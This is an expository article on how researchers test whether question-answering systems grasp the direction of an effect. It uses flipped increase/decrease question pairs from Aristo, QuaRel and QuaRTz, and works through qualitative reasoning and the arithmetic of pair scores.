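# Testing whether question-answering systems know which way an effect goes: flipped questions about increase and decrease

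## What it means to track direction, and where the question came from

A question-answering system is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, either by writing one or by picking from a list. Many of the questions people ask these systems are about how one thing changes when another goes up or down. A simple way to check whether a system understands such an effect is to ask about it twice, changing a word like "increase" to "decrease" the second time, and see whether the answer changes as it should.

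Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) gave a small example from their own system, Aristo, in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*. Aristo had to choose from three answers to the question of how city administrators can encourage energy conservation. The researchers then reversed the wording of two of the answers.

| Option | Original | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A | lowering parking fees | lowering parking fees |
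| B | decreasing the cost of gasoline | increasing the cost of gasoline (correct, and Aristo's choice) |
| C | lowering the cost of bus and subway fares (correct, and Aristo's choice) | raising the cost of bus and subway fares |

Aristo correctly answered C to the original question and B to the flipped one. Lower fares reduce driving, and so does more expensive gasoline, so the gasoline option becomes the one that saves energy when the wording changes. Option A was probably left unchanged because higher parking fees also discourage driving, and flipping it would have given the question two good answers. Because A did not change, a system that simply abandoned C when its wording changed would have had an even chance of choosing B, so one pair like this proves little.

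The example involves only qualitative direction, meaning whether a quantity goes up or down, and not amounts. Words such as increase, decrease, more, less, higher and lower express this direction. An influence also has a sign, which is positive if raising the cause raises the outcome and negative if it lowers the outcome. For instance, the price of gasoline has a negative influence on how much people drive.

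### Aristo and its exam result

The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle developed Aristo, which grew out of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's ambition to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could store and explain scientific knowledge. In a 2003 pilot project, people translated 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and the questions at the end of the chapter into formal statements by hand. That worked on a small scale, but a larger successor could not acquire knowledge reliably or handle questions in full natural language. In 2013 the institute started again with school science. Aristo was meant to gather most of its knowledge automatically and answer exam questions exactly as written.

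The finished system had eight components, or "solvers", each of which approached multiple-choice questions differently. The simplest searched about 280 gigabytes of text, mostly web pages, for a sentence resembling the question combined with each option in turn. Another measured how often words from the question and words from the option appeared within ten words of each other, compared with chance. The solvers that came to dominate used language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text by predicting missing words. The institute further trained two existing models, BERT and RoBERTa, on multiple-choice questions from reading-comprehension tests and science exams. For each new question, Aristo retrieved relevant sentences, and the models used them to evaluate each option. According to GeekWire, Aristo finally weighted the scores from the different solvers and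 selected the most likely choice.

The main test was the New York Regents science exam for Grade 8, which pupils take at about 13 or 14. The best system of 2016 had scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade science challenge. Aristo scored 91.6% on the Regents questions, answering 109 of 119 unseen questions correctly, and more than 83% on the Grade 12 equivalent. These figures cover only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up roughly a quarter of the Grade 8 exam.

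One of the eight solvers dealt with direction explicitly. It drew on 50,000 statements about influences, such as that a sunscreen with a higher protection factor protects the skin for longer, and had learned how to apply them from 3,800 practice questions. If "lower" were changed to "higher" in a question about sunscreen, this solver would change its answer. But it responded only to the small subset of questions whose wording matched certain patterns, and it made so little difference to the exam score that Clark and colleagues left it out of their reported results.

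In informal tests, they found that replacing "increase" with "decrease" in a question would typically lead Aristo to change its answer correctly, and they took this to suggest "some latent knowledge of qualitative direction". They didn't report how many questions they tried or give a rate more precise than "typically". They then measured the ability with pairs of questions, and Aristo got both right 67.1% of the time. But the phrase about latent knowledge describes the informal tests, and its meaning is less clear than it seems.

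### What a correctly changed answer could mean

There are at least four abilities that someone might have in mind when they say that a system knows about direction.

In the least demanding sense, a system tracks direction if its answer depends on whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". A system could do this by blind switching, changing its answer whenever a direction word changes, without any information about how the two quantities are related.

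Tracking direction requires more than learning the sign of an influence. A system might have learned that more expensive gasoline means less driving, perhaps because it has encountered that sentence many times, and still answer incorrectly when a question mentions cheaper gasoline. To answer correctly, it has to combine the sign with the direction word and infer that a fall in the price leads to a rise in driving.

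A person may also know why the influence holds. Higher gasoline prices reduce driving because each trip costs more and some people have another way to travel. Knowing this, unlike knowing only the sign, lets a person see when the influence will be weak, as in a town with no buses or for people whose employer pays for the fuel.

These abilities can exist separately, as an older kind of program shows. Crouse and Forbus (2016), in *Elementary School Science as a Cognitive System Domain*, worked on qualitative reasoning, a branch of AI that represents the world in terms of more and less instead of exact numbers. One of their exam questions is whether a pan of rainwater that dries up in four hours on a hot day would have dried up slower, faster or in the same time on a cool day. Their program handles the direction word with a statement that cool things have less temperature than hot things. Another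 statement specifies that the rate of evaporation depends on temperature, with a positive sign. A general procedure for comparing two situations combines the two statements and derives the answer that the water would disappear more slowly. These pieces belong to a description of evaporation as a process, with conditions for when it happens and consequences for the amount of liquid, which gives at least a modest account of why. Anyone can inspect each piece of the program. Building it required a lot of manual work: the researchers translated the questions into formal queries themselves, and extending the program's scientific knowledge took them about two months. The program then solved all 31 of the questions they considered standard for the field.

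A language model has no such pieces to inspect. Its knowledge is spread over millions of numerical weights, so Clark and colleagues had to argue from behaviour. If "typically" is accurate, I think most readers would grant that Aristo does more than notice the direction word. Regents questions generally have four options, so a system that blindly switched from its first answer to one of the other three would usually be wrong. Correct changes therefore suggest that Aristo has picked up something about the influence. They do not show whether it combined a sign with a direction word or had simply met text in which the new wording and the new answer occur together. Clark and colleagues recognised part of this problem, noting that their measured score reflects "both knowledge and polarity reasoning", where polarity is their word for the handling of reversed comparatives. A changed answer is hardly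 any evidence that Aristo knows why an influence holds.

### Sign and causal orientation

In the study of causes, "direction" can also mean causal orientation, which is which of two variables is the cause and which is the effect. This is easily confused with the sign of the effect. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, use the example of the altitude of weather stations and the average temperature there. Higher places tend to be colder, so the sign is negative. Altitude is the cause and temperature the effect, because carrying a thermometer up a mountain lowers the reading, but heating a village does not lower its altitude. The sign does not show which variable is the cause, so a person could know that high places are cold and still have the cause and effect the wrong way round.

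Working out from data alone which of two quantities causes the other is a hard research problem. Mooij and colleagues assembled 100 pairs of quantities with a known cause and effect, and one of the best methods they tried identified the cause in 63% of them, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Questions about increase and decrease usually make clear which thing is influencing the other. The economics test questions in *EconCausal* (2025), for example, name a treatment and an outcome and ask a language model only for the sign of the effect, with "none" and "mixed" as further options. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) uses "causal direction" for two kinds of question pairs, though a model could be good at one kind and poor at the other. The first kind exchanges "cause" for "prevent", which reverses the sign, and the second exchanges the cause and the effect,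 which reverses the orientation.

### Two senses of "latent"

The word "latent" in the remark about Aristo also needs care because psychologists have used it since Blodgett's 1929 experiments with rats, which Tolman developed in the 1940s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) define the ability as learning information that is useless for the present task but may help with a future one, and they argue that AI systems mostly lack it. For example, a language model that has learned from its training text that X is Y's son often cannot answer that Y is X's parent.

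Clark and colleagues meant something similar. Aristo had trained on reading-comprehension and science questions, but not on the tests they used to probe its handling of direction. This restriction was sensible because they already knew Aristo could do those tests almost perfectly after practising on them. The case is still weaker than that of the rats. Some science exam questions are about what happens when a quantity rises or falls, so a sense of direction was somewhat useful to Aristo during training. It is fairer to say that Aristo acquired the skill without training on the tests than that it learned something irrelevant to its task.

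In the other, nearly opposite sense, knowledge is latent when a system has it but its answers fail to express it. Ding and Zhang report that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity recovered the right answer about 97% of the time, while the model's own yes-or-no answers were right about half the time. This sense doesn't apply to the informal tests of Aristo, where the evidence for the knowledge was that the answers were right.

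### Why the exam score does not settle it

Inferring from Aristo's exam score that it had qualitative knowledge skips these distinctions. Crouse and Forbus examined the 245 questions in six Grade 4 Regents science exams to see how many require such knowledge. They put 31 in their standard category and found another 38 that need qualitative reasoning together with visual reasoning or more knowledge of the everyday world. Adding the rounded shares of 13% and 16%, they concluded that at least 29% of the questions need qualitative knowledge, and that a pupil with none could score at most 71%. Aristo might seem to have had the knowledge because it scored 91.6%, well above that limit.

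Guessing does not explain the gap, because a pupil who answered everything else correctly and guessed at the remaining 29%, with four options each, would reach only about 78%. The problem is applying the 29% to Aristo, because Crouse and Forbus studied younger children's exams and included the diagrams and written answers that Aristo's result leaves out. They also counted more than questions about direction. Another question about the pan of rainwater asks which process made the water disappear, and the answer (evaporation) calls for qualitative knowledge in their sense although nothing in the question goes up or down. Clark and colleagues described the number of qualitative questions in their own data as small. If only a handful of the 119 Grade 8 questions depended on direction, Aristo could have missed every one and still scored above 90%.

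A program can also get a question right without the knowledge a person would need to answer it. A solver that searches for matching sentences can answer correctly whenever somebody has written the answer down. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, argue more generally that models sometimes reach right answers for the wrong reasons, which inflates their scores on tests that check only the final answer.

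The way a test presents its options can affect a system's score as much as what the system knows. Aristo judged each option separately, which is an awkward way to decide which of four objects is most likely to float. In *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) tried both arrangements with a later language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the harder part of ARC, the Allen Institute's public collection of school science questions. With the same knowledge of science, the model scored 64% when shown the options one at a time and 93% when shown them all at once. Three other 2024 models, from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, also scored between 91% and 93% when shown all the options, so questions of this kind no longer distinguish strong systems well.

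But even a fresh and difficult exam would have the same weakness for this purpose, because it would normally include only one form of each question. The rainwater question is about a cooler day, and the answer is "slower". A system that understands evaporation would answer correctly, but so would one that happens to favour the word "slower". To tell them apart, the examiner would also have to ask about a hotter day.

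## How the sign of an influence determines the answer

A pupil who knows that heat speeds up evaporation can answer the rainwater question for a hotter day as well as for a cooler one. The answer depends on the sign of the influence and the direction in which the cause changes. If +1 stands for an increase or a positive influence, and −1 for a decrease or a negative influence, the rule is a multiplication:

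direction of the outcome = sign of the influence × direction of the cause

For example, more rain makes surfaces damper, so rain has a positive influence on dampness. If rain increases, the product of the influence and the change is +1 × +1 = +1, so surfaces get damper. If rain decreases, the product is +1 × −1 = −1, so they get drier. Friction has a negative influence on the speed of a sliding box. More friction gives −1 × +1 = −1, so the box goes slower, and less friction gives −1 × −1 = +1, so it goes faster.

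Many questions also contain a direction word for the outcome, as in "Does more rain make surfaces damper?" The answer is yes if that word matches the direction the rule gives. There are four such questions about each influence.

| Change in the cause | Outcome in the question | Rain and dampness (positive) | Friction and speed (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Damper / faster | Yes | No |
| Less | Damper / faster | No | Yes |
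| More | Drier / slower | No | Yes |
| Less | Drier / slower | Yes | No |

Changing either the cause word or the outcome word reverses the answer. Changing both leaves it as it was, because the two reversals cancel.

Someone who had the sign backwards, and thought that rain dries surfaces, would give the answers in the friction column to the questions about rain. All four answers would be wrong, but they would reverse wherever the correct answers do, so reversing answers in the right places doesn't show that someone has the sign right.

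### The rule in qualitative physics

Reasoning with signs became a research subject in qualitative physics, the part of qualitative reasoning that deals with physical systems. Johan de Kleer developed an early method that marks each quantity as increasing, decreasing, constant or indeterminate after something disturbs the system. It could predict that water in a kettle on a lit stove would get hotter, but not that the water would eventually boil.

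*Qualitative Process Theory* (Forbus, 1984) gives a fuller account in which all physical change comes from processes, such as heat flow and boiling. It expresses many of the links between quantities as "qualitative proportionalities". One quantity is positively proportional to another if the function that determines the first always increases as the second increases, and negatively proportional if that function always decreases. For example, the level of water in a cup is positively proportional to the amount of water in it.

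Knowing that the amount of water has a positive influence on its level reveals very little about the function relating them. The level could equal the amount, its square, or the amount multiplied by the temperature, and the influence would still be positive over a suitable range. A system can therefore get the direction of a change right and its size wrong. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three language models made 60 numerical predictions under invented laws of physics. None had the wrong sign, but 23 gave a ratio that follows only from real physics.

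Unlike an ordinary equation, a proportionality specifies which quantity affects which. Force equals mass times acceleration, and one can solve that equation for any of the three quantities. But pushing a cart harder makes it accelerate more and does not change its mass. Forbus therefore made acceleration depend positively on force and negatively on mass, with no dependence in the other direction.

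He also sketched a way to compare a situation with a slightly different one, for example to work out whether water would boil sooner on a hotter stove. Weld (1987), in *Comparative Analysis*, formalised this kind of problem and used it to explain why a heavier block on a spring takes longer to bounce up and down. Asking what would happen if a cause were higher or lower is a simple case of the same problem.

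### When the sign is not enough

If a wet pavement gets more rain and more sunshine on the same day, the rain makes it damper and the sunshine dries it. In Forbus's table for adding signs, two positive influences give a positive result, but when one is positive and the other negative, the result has the sign of the larger one. Without information about their sizes, the correct answer is that the pavement could end up either damper or drier.

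Questions about a single influence avoid this by assuming that nothing else changes. Lian and Forbus (2025), in *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation*, make the assumption explicit by reading a proportionality as holding "all else being equal". System dynamics, a field that models feedback in businesses and other complex systems, has a similar convention. Schoenberg and Eberlein (2020), in *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis*, define the sign of a link by how the outcome would have changed if only that cause had changed. By this definition, rain has a positive influence on dampness even on a day when the sun dries the pavement.

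Holding other causes fixed does not always help, because one cause can affect an outcome by two routes. Exercise uses up energy but also makes people hungrier, so its effect on weight depends on which is stronger. Schoenberg and Eberlein point out that what looks like a single link in a model may hide several paths, possibly with opposite signs. (Along any one path, the signs multiply.)

Some recent tests of language models treat this uncertainty as part of the correct answer. *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) uses a simulator to list every behaviour that a qualitative description of an electrical, mechanical or thermal device allows. An outcome is possible if it occurs in at least one of these behaviours and necessary if it occurs in all of them. GPT-5.5, the best of the nine models tested, answered 60.9% of 1,120 questions correctly. Its score fell from 76.1% on the least complex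 questions to 38.0% on the most complex. Many questions require several judgements, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so these figures do not show how often the model gets an individual sign wrong.

Forbus's definition also requires the function to only increase or only decrease. Water helps a dry houseplant grow, but too much can kill it, so water's influence on growth has no single sign. The rule still works on either side of the point where growth peaks, if the question makes clear how wet the soil already is.

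In other cases the sign depends on a different quantity. Forbus gives the example

Q₀ = (a − b × Q₂) × Q₁

Raising Q₁ raises Q₀ if b × Q₂ is less than a, lowers it if b × Q₂ is greater than a, and has no effect if the two are equal. For example, Q₀ could be roughly how quickly a room warms up, where Q₁ is how far a window is open, Q₂ is the indoor temperature, a is the outdoor temperature and b is 1. Opening the window wider warms the room on a hot day and cools it on a cold one. This is why Forbus usually placed proportionalities inside descriptions that specify when they apply. Some economic effects also change sign from one setting to another.

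The sign of an influence also depends on how the outcome is named. Lian and Forbus discuss a question about what happens to air quality when a city begins to produce more pollutants. Pollutants have a negative influence on air quality but a positive influence on air pollution. Replacing "air quality" with "air pollution" therefore reverses the correct answer, just as flipping a direction word would, even though nothing about the city has changed. If a tester also changes "more pollutants" to "fewer pollutants", the two changes cancel and the correct answer stays the same.

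### QuaRel

The Allen Institute, which developed Aristo, also built the first question set devoted to these relationships. The set, *QUAREL* (Tafjord, Clark and colleagues, 2018), contains 2,771 short, two-option story questions. They involve 19 kinds of quantity, including friction, heat, loudness and how much a person sweats. According to *A Generate-Validate Approach to Answering Questions about Qualitative Relationships* (2019), 25 relations connect pairs of these quantities.

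Paid online workers wrote the questions. Each worker received a relation in plain English (for example, an object travels slower on a surface with more friction) and chose two things or situations to compare in a story. Their wording varied a great deal. Besides "smoother", they wrote "less bumpy", "not as rough" and "easier on my feet". A phrase like "less bumpy" takes an extra step to interpret, because bumpiness is the opposite of smoothness and "less" reverses the direction again.

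In one question, a boy called Alan finds that his toy car goes a longer way on a wooden floor than on carpet, and the options are that the carpet or the floor has more resistance. Tafjord and colleagues wanted a program to translate each story into a logical form, which is a formal statement of what the story reports and what each option claims. They called the two situations being compared "worlds". Here world 1 is the car on wood and world 2 is the car on carpet, and the translation has three parts:

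- Story: `qrel(distance, higher, world1)`
- Option A: `qrel(friction, higher, world2)`
- Option B: `qrel(friction, higher, world1)`

A small reasoning program then applies the stored relation that friction has a negative influence on distance. Distance is higher in world 1, so friction must be higher in world 2, and the answer is the carpet. The program can infer the cause from the effect using only the sign, because when two quantities always move in opposite directions, the direction of one gives the direction of the other, whichever is the cause. But this assumes that the floors do not differ in another important way, such as slope.

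The stored relations were also cruder than Forbus's. Crouse and Forbus noted in a later paper on QuaRel, *Towards High-Precision Understanding of Comparative Analysis Problems Expressed in Natural Language*, that the stored relations do not specify what kinds of objects they apply to. More friction, for example, slows a sliding box but helps a car whose wheels are spinning on ice to get moving.

Tafjord and colleagues first tried text search and word association, two simple methods that Aristo also used. These methods scored 48.6% and 50.5%, no better than guessing, as one would expect if changing "more" to "less" reverses the answer but leaves nearly all the other words unchanged.

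Their neural network for translating stories into logical forms, QuaSP, did only slightly better, at 56.1%. About 70% of its errors on a development set came from confusing the two worlds. This mistake acts like an extra −1 in the multiplication, so the program can identify the right quantities and use the right sign but still choose the wrong option. QuaSP produced exactly the right logical form for 32.2% of the test questions. If it answered all of those correctly, it got only about 35% of the others right, which is worse than guessing at random.

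An improved version, QuaSP+, first found the phrases that described each situation and replaced them with the labels WORLD1 and WORLD2. This was difficult because a story might use "grass" in one sentence and "his yard" in the next for the same situation. The change raised the score to 68.7%. A person who answered the development questions scored 96.4%.

Later systems mostly relied on language models. Ren, Huang and Gao (2021), in *Prediction or Comparison*, compared several of them with their own.

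| System | Accuracy on the QuaRel test questions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| QuaSP | 56.1% |
| QuaSP+ | 68.7% |
| Generate-validate method | 76.6% |
| BERT, after extra training on reading-comprehension exams | 79.9% |
| RoBERTa | 80.0% |
| Ren and colleagues' system | 86.8% |

These scores are weak evidence of whether the systems knew the signs. The reasoning program behind QuaSP stored all the relations, and the standard set-up for BERT and RoBERTa supplied the relevant knowledge with the question. The systems had to understand the story and apply a relation they were given.

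### Prediction and comparison

Dividing every question into two worlds suits QuaRel because its authors designed the questions that way. Lian and Forbus call the division "a lazy abstraction" that fails when a question involves more things or more quantities. Some questions only ask what happens when something changes, without comparing two objects.

Ren and colleagues distinguished prediction questions from comparison questions. In a prediction question, a cause changes in one situation. In one of their examples, the question is what happens to the gravitational pull between two clay balls when somebody adds clay to them. In a comparison question, the cause is greater in one situation than in another, as when two very heavy planets are compared with two light ones. Both kinds follow the same rule, which has four cases. For prediction, the cause rises or falls, and its influence is positive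 or negative. For comparison, the cause is instead greater in the first situation or in the second, and its influence is again positive or negative.

Their system had separate components for these steps, which shows where it went wrong. They trained the components on *QuaRTz* (2019), a successor to QuaRel that has no fixed list of relations. The system identified the sign of the influence correctly 88.8% of the time and the direction of the cause 91.5% of the time. For comparison questions, it correctly judged which situation had more of the cause 84.6% of the time. A mistake in one of these steps reverses the conclusion, but a mistake in both the sign and the direction still gives the right answer.

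The two kinds of question overlap. A reader can treat the planet question as a prediction by considering only the heavy pair, whose large masses imply a strong pull. But the comparison form can be flipped by swapping the heavy and light planets, without changing a direction word.

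## Building a pair of flipped questions and scoring it

A writer can reverse a question about direction in many ways, such as changing "more rain" to "less rain", having someone relax a rubber band instead of stretching it, or asking about the lighter planet instead of the heavier one. A program that only replaced "increase" with "decrease" would miss most of these, so the Allen Institute had people write the reversed questions for *QuaRTz*, the successor to QuaRel. In each resulting "flipped pair", the two questions differ in a direction word or its equivalent, so that the correct answer changes.

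### How people wrote the QuaRTz pairs

The researchers first searched a large collection of text for words such as "increase" and "faster", and picked out 400 sentences about how one quantity affects another. (The Allen Institute for AI's page for the data lists 405, including some short paragraphs.) One is "More rain causes damper surfaces." Because the sentence states the relation, the questions can be about almost anything.

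Each online worker read a sentence and filled in a short form naming the two quantities and the direction of each. If the sentence was that a smaller mass means a greater acceleration for a given force, the worker would enter "less mass" and "more acceleration". The worker then wrote a two-option question applying the sentence to a particular situation. For a sentence about rain, the question was whether more rain causes wetter land or drier land.

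A second group of workers checked each question's answer and quality, and marked the words that expressed each direction. They then rewrote the question so that the answer switched. The rain question became one about less rain, with the same two options, and the correct answer changed from "wetter land" to "drier land". The researchers rejected or repaired the questions that workers had marked as poor. The final set had 3,864 questions in 1,932 pairs, or almost five pairs for each sentence. The researchers set aside 784 questions (392 pairs) as a test set and kept all questions about the same sentence in the same part of the data.

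The workers could make any edits that changed the answer, which ruled out some edits that reversed two things at once. Suppose the sentence is "Taller people are stronger." If Sue is taller than Joe and the question asks about Sue, the answer is "stronger." Making Sue shorter changes the answer to "weaker," but also asking about Joe instead of Sue changes it back to "stronger."

### Why each question needed a partner

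The workers who wrote the original questions tended to copy the direction of the sentence they were given, reversing it only about 10% of the time. A program could therefore answer most of the original questions by choosing the option that most resembles the sentence. For example, "wetter land" resembles "damper surfaces", so the program would choose it whether the question is about more rain or less rain. That answer is right only for more rain, so the program would get exactly one question in the pair right, however good it was at spotting similar phrases.

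A model trained on only the original questions did worse than chance on the flipped ones.

A question is "flipped" relative to its partner, not relative to the sentence. For example, one flipped question is about whether a structure with an increased surface area will increase or decrease in functioning, and its sentence states that an increased surface area increases functioning. The original question was presumably about a reduced surface area. Flipped questions are harder overall only because most of the originals copied the sentence.

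Some flipped questions contain mistakes. In the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, one flipped question has Ian comparing two objects that each have few colliding particles. The options are that "the object with many colliding particles" has a lower or a higher concentration of particles. The answer key gives "lower", although according to the accompanying sentence, particles at higher concentrations are more likely to collide. The worker seems to have changed "many" to "few" in one place but not in the options. A system that understood collisions would choose "higher" and be marked wrong. It would also get no credit for the pair, so mistakes in the data matter more when both answers have to be right.

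To measure how well people do, three annotators independently answered a random sample of 100 QuaRTz questions, with the relevant sentence in front of them. Their item accuracy, the share of individual questions answered correctly, averaged 95.0%. Their answers don't provide a pair score, the share of flipped pairs in which both answers are correct, because a random sample of that size would contain only about one complete pair.

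### Aristo's 67.1%

Clark and colleagues used QuaRTz to measure what they called polarity, and counted a pair as correct only if Aristo answered both questions correctly. A system that guessed each answer independently would have a 50% chance of getting each question right, and so a 25% chance of getting both right. Aristo got 67.1% of pairs right. Clark and colleagues compared this with 25% and gave Aristo a D+.

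Aristo's main language models were not trained on QuaRTz before this test, but its specialist solver for questions about direction almost certainly was. The sunscreen question that Clark and colleagues use to illustrate the solver appears word for word in QuaRTz. Aristo as a whole was therefore untrained on QuaRTz only if they switched this solver off for the test, which would be consistent with their leaving it out of the other results.

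For a system not trained on such questions, 67.1% was a large improvement. The institute had previously used QuaRTz to test a BERT model trained on general science questions. That model answered 54.6% of the test questions correctly but only 33.2% of the flipped ones, so it can't have got both questions right in more than 33.2% of pairs. If Clark and colleagues used similar questions, Aristo's score was at least double the BERT model's score on pairs.

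Clark and colleagues don't say what text they gave Aristo for this test, though they do for a separate test of negation. If they supplied the QuaRTz sentence with each question, Aristo only had to interpret a relation and apply it, as the human annotators did. If Aristo searched for its own text, as it did in the science exams, its language models would have received up to ten sentences, which might or might not have stated the relation. The 67.1% would then be more impressive, because Aristo would have had to find or recall the relation as well as apply it.

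Clark and colleagues caution that the score mixes knowledge with polarity reasoning, which matters most if Aristo did not have the sentence. One QuaRTz question is about what happens to the melting point of rock when Mona adds more water to her cauldron of melting rock. Many people who are perfectly comfortable with "more" and "less" would lose the pair because they don't know that the melting point decreases. A geologist would know this but could still lose the pair by misreading a question about less water.

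Everyday language also causes failures. In a sample of 100 QuaRTz questions, about 68% expressed a comparison differently from the sentence, and about 35% required common sense or an indirect step. In one case, the sentence mentioned "higher temperatures" and the question mentioned a broken air conditioner. Someone who knows the effect of heat, and can reverse it when necessary, must still infer from the broken air conditioner that the room is hot.

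### What the two answers reveal

A person who didn't know how water affects the melting point of rock would probably not guess separately on the two questions. They might suppose that water raises the melting point, and then answer "increase" for more water and "decrease" for less. Both answers would be wrong, but both would have been right if they had supposed the opposite. This is blind switching, and it gives a pair score of 50% when the guesses about the signs are no better than chance. The 25% baseline that Clark and colleagues used is the score for independent guesses, and it is too low for a system that handles direction words well but doesn't know the sign.

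The system can do this without seeing the two questions together. Some accident of its training might make it tend to answer "increase" when a question mentions more water and "decrease" when it mentions less.

A little arithmetic shows what else could lie behind a pair score. Let

- a be the share of pairs in which both answers are right,
- b be the share in which both are wrong, and
- s be the share in which the system gives the same answer twice.

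When there are two options and the correct one switches, giving the same answer twice always produces one right answer and one wrong one. Changing the answer produces either two right answers or two wrong ones. Every pair therefore belongs to one of the three groups, and a + b + s = 1. Pairs with both answers right contribute fully to the item accuracy, and pairs with the same answer twice contribute half:

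item accuracy = a + s/2

Since s = 1 − a − b, this is the same as

a − b = 2 × item accuracy − 1

Item accuracy therefore determines the difference between a and b, but not either value separately. For example, suppose two systems each answer 80% of the questions correctly, so that a − b is 60%. The first could get 60% of pairs entirely right and give the same answer twice in the other 40%, in which case it often fails to respond to the direction word but never reverses an influence. The second could get 80% of pairs entirely right and 20% entirely wrong, in which case it always responds to the direction word but has the wrong sign for a fifth of the pairs.

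When item accuracy is 50% or more, the pair score must be between 2 × item accuracy − 1 and item accuracy. If the human accuracy of 95.0% held for all of QuaRTz, the human pair score would be between 90% and 95%. Comparing Aristo's 67.1% with that range is fairer than comparing it with 95.0%.

The table gives the expected results for some simple kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Both right (a) | Both wrong (b) | Same answer twice (s) | Item accuracy |
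|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every sign and applies it correctly | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Applies every sign backwards | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses each question separately | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Switches blindly | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always repeats its first answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Separate guessing, blind switching and repetition all give an item accuracy of 50% without any knowledge of the influences. Their pair scores are 25%, 50% and 0%, respectively. A system with a strong preference for one answer, such as "yes", would behave like one that repeats its answer.

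These percentages apply only when each question has two options. With more options, both formulas still work if s counts the pairs with exactly one right answer. But a system guessing separately on each question among four options would get both right only one time in 16, and a system could give the same wrong answer twice. Tests that add a third option such as "no effect" therefore need their own chance levels.

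### How much knowledge 67.1% implies

Suppose that Aristo knew the influence in a share k of the pairs and always got both questions right in those. If it guessed each question separately in the rest, it would also get a quarter of the rest right:

a = k + (1 − k)/4

With a at 67.1%, k is about 56%. If it instead switched blindly when it lacked the knowledge, it would get half of the rest right:

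a = k + (1 − k)/2

Under this assumption, k is only about 34%. If the system instead always repeated its first answer when it lacked the knowledge, it would get no pairs right by luck, and k would be 67%. The three assumptions imply different values for everything except the pair score.

| What Aristo does without knowledge | Pairs it knows (k) | Both wrong (b) | Same answer twice (s) | Item accuracy |
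|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses each question separately | 56% | 11% | 22% | 78% |
| Switches blindly | 34% | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Repeats its first answer | 67% | 0% | 33% | 84% |

This is a simple model, and real systems are likely to do a mixture of these things. But it shows that the same pair score could come from knowing a third of the influences or two thirds of them. Item accuracy would help a lot in estimating k. In every row, k equals a − b, because luck produces as many pairs with both answers right as with both wrong. So if Aristo's item accuracy had been 78%, the estimate would be 56% however it answered when it lacked the knowledge.

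The scoring model fails when a system firmly holds wrong beliefs. Suppose a system knows the sign in 60% of pairs, firmly believes the wrong sign in 20%, and guesses each question separately in the remaining 20%. It would get both questions right in 65% of pairs, both wrong in 25%, and one of each in 10%. The formula for separate guessing would estimate its knowledge at 53%, and a − b would give 40%. Both estimates are below the true 60% because the formulas count the pairs missed through false belief as unlucky guesses, and so discount too many of the correct pairs as lucky ones.

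The model can also overestimate how much a program knows. The workers labeled the influence positive in 1,386 of the 1,932 QuaRTz pairs. A program that interpreted all the wording perfectly but assumed every influence was positive would therefore get both questions right in about 72% of pairs, which is higher than Aristo's score. No real program is likely to be that extreme, but even a mild tendency to assume that more of one thing means more of another would raise its score. Separate pair scores for positive and negative influences would reveal this tendency.

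Chance variation adds further uncertainty. If Clark and colleagues used the 392 pairs in the QuaRTz test set, the usual margin of error on 67.1% would be about five percentage points either way. The margin on the 34% blind-switching estimate would be about nine points, because that formula doubles any error in the pair score.

The most useful results to publish are the three shares, a, b and s, and the number of pairs. A large s suggests that the system doesn't respond to the direction word, while a large b suggests that it responds but often gets the sign wrong. Neither the pair score nor the item accuracy alone distinguishes these two problems.

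### QuaRTz scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use QuaRTz, but rarely to study direction. Lian and Forbus used only its background sentences, as input to a program that extracts quantities and whether each goes up or down. For example, from a sentence about particles moving more slowly and the temperature being lower, the program should extract decreases in speed and temperature.

Other papers include the questions as one test among several and report only item accuracy. *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (Son, Jung and Baik, 2026) compares ways to combine copies of a language model, each trained on a different task, into one system. A copy of T5-large trained on QuaRTz scored 87.8%, and the combined systems scored between 50.5% and 87.1%. The system that scored 50.5% might have been guessing, switching blindly or repeating one answer, and its pair score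 could have been anything from 1% to 50.5%.

The highest recent scores come from Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* They wanted to predict when a model's answer is wrong, so they collected answers from six openly available models that write out their reasoning first. These included answers to 1,000 questions from the QuaRTz training set, each given with its background sentence. They discarded failed outputs, such as empty answers and endless repetition, before calculating accuracy. In the last column of the table, those failures count as wrong answers.

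| Model | Answers kept | Item accuracy | Accuracy out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 996 | 94% | 94% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 990 | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 991 | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 990 | 93% | 92% |
| Magistral-Small | 992 | 88% | 88% |
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | 815 | 79% | 64% |

The best two models score about as well as the human annotators, who also had the sentence. The questions and answers have been public since 2019, so some may have been in the models' training data. As with QuaRel, the models were given the relation with the question, so the scores are weak evidence that they had already learned it.

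Neither paper gives a pair score, and there appears to be no published QuaRTz pair score for any 2025 or 2026 model. If QwQ-32B's accuracy were also 94% on a set made up only of complete pairs, its pair score would be between 88% and 94%. That would be far above Aristo's 67.1%, although the comparison would be unfair if Aristo was not given the background sentence.

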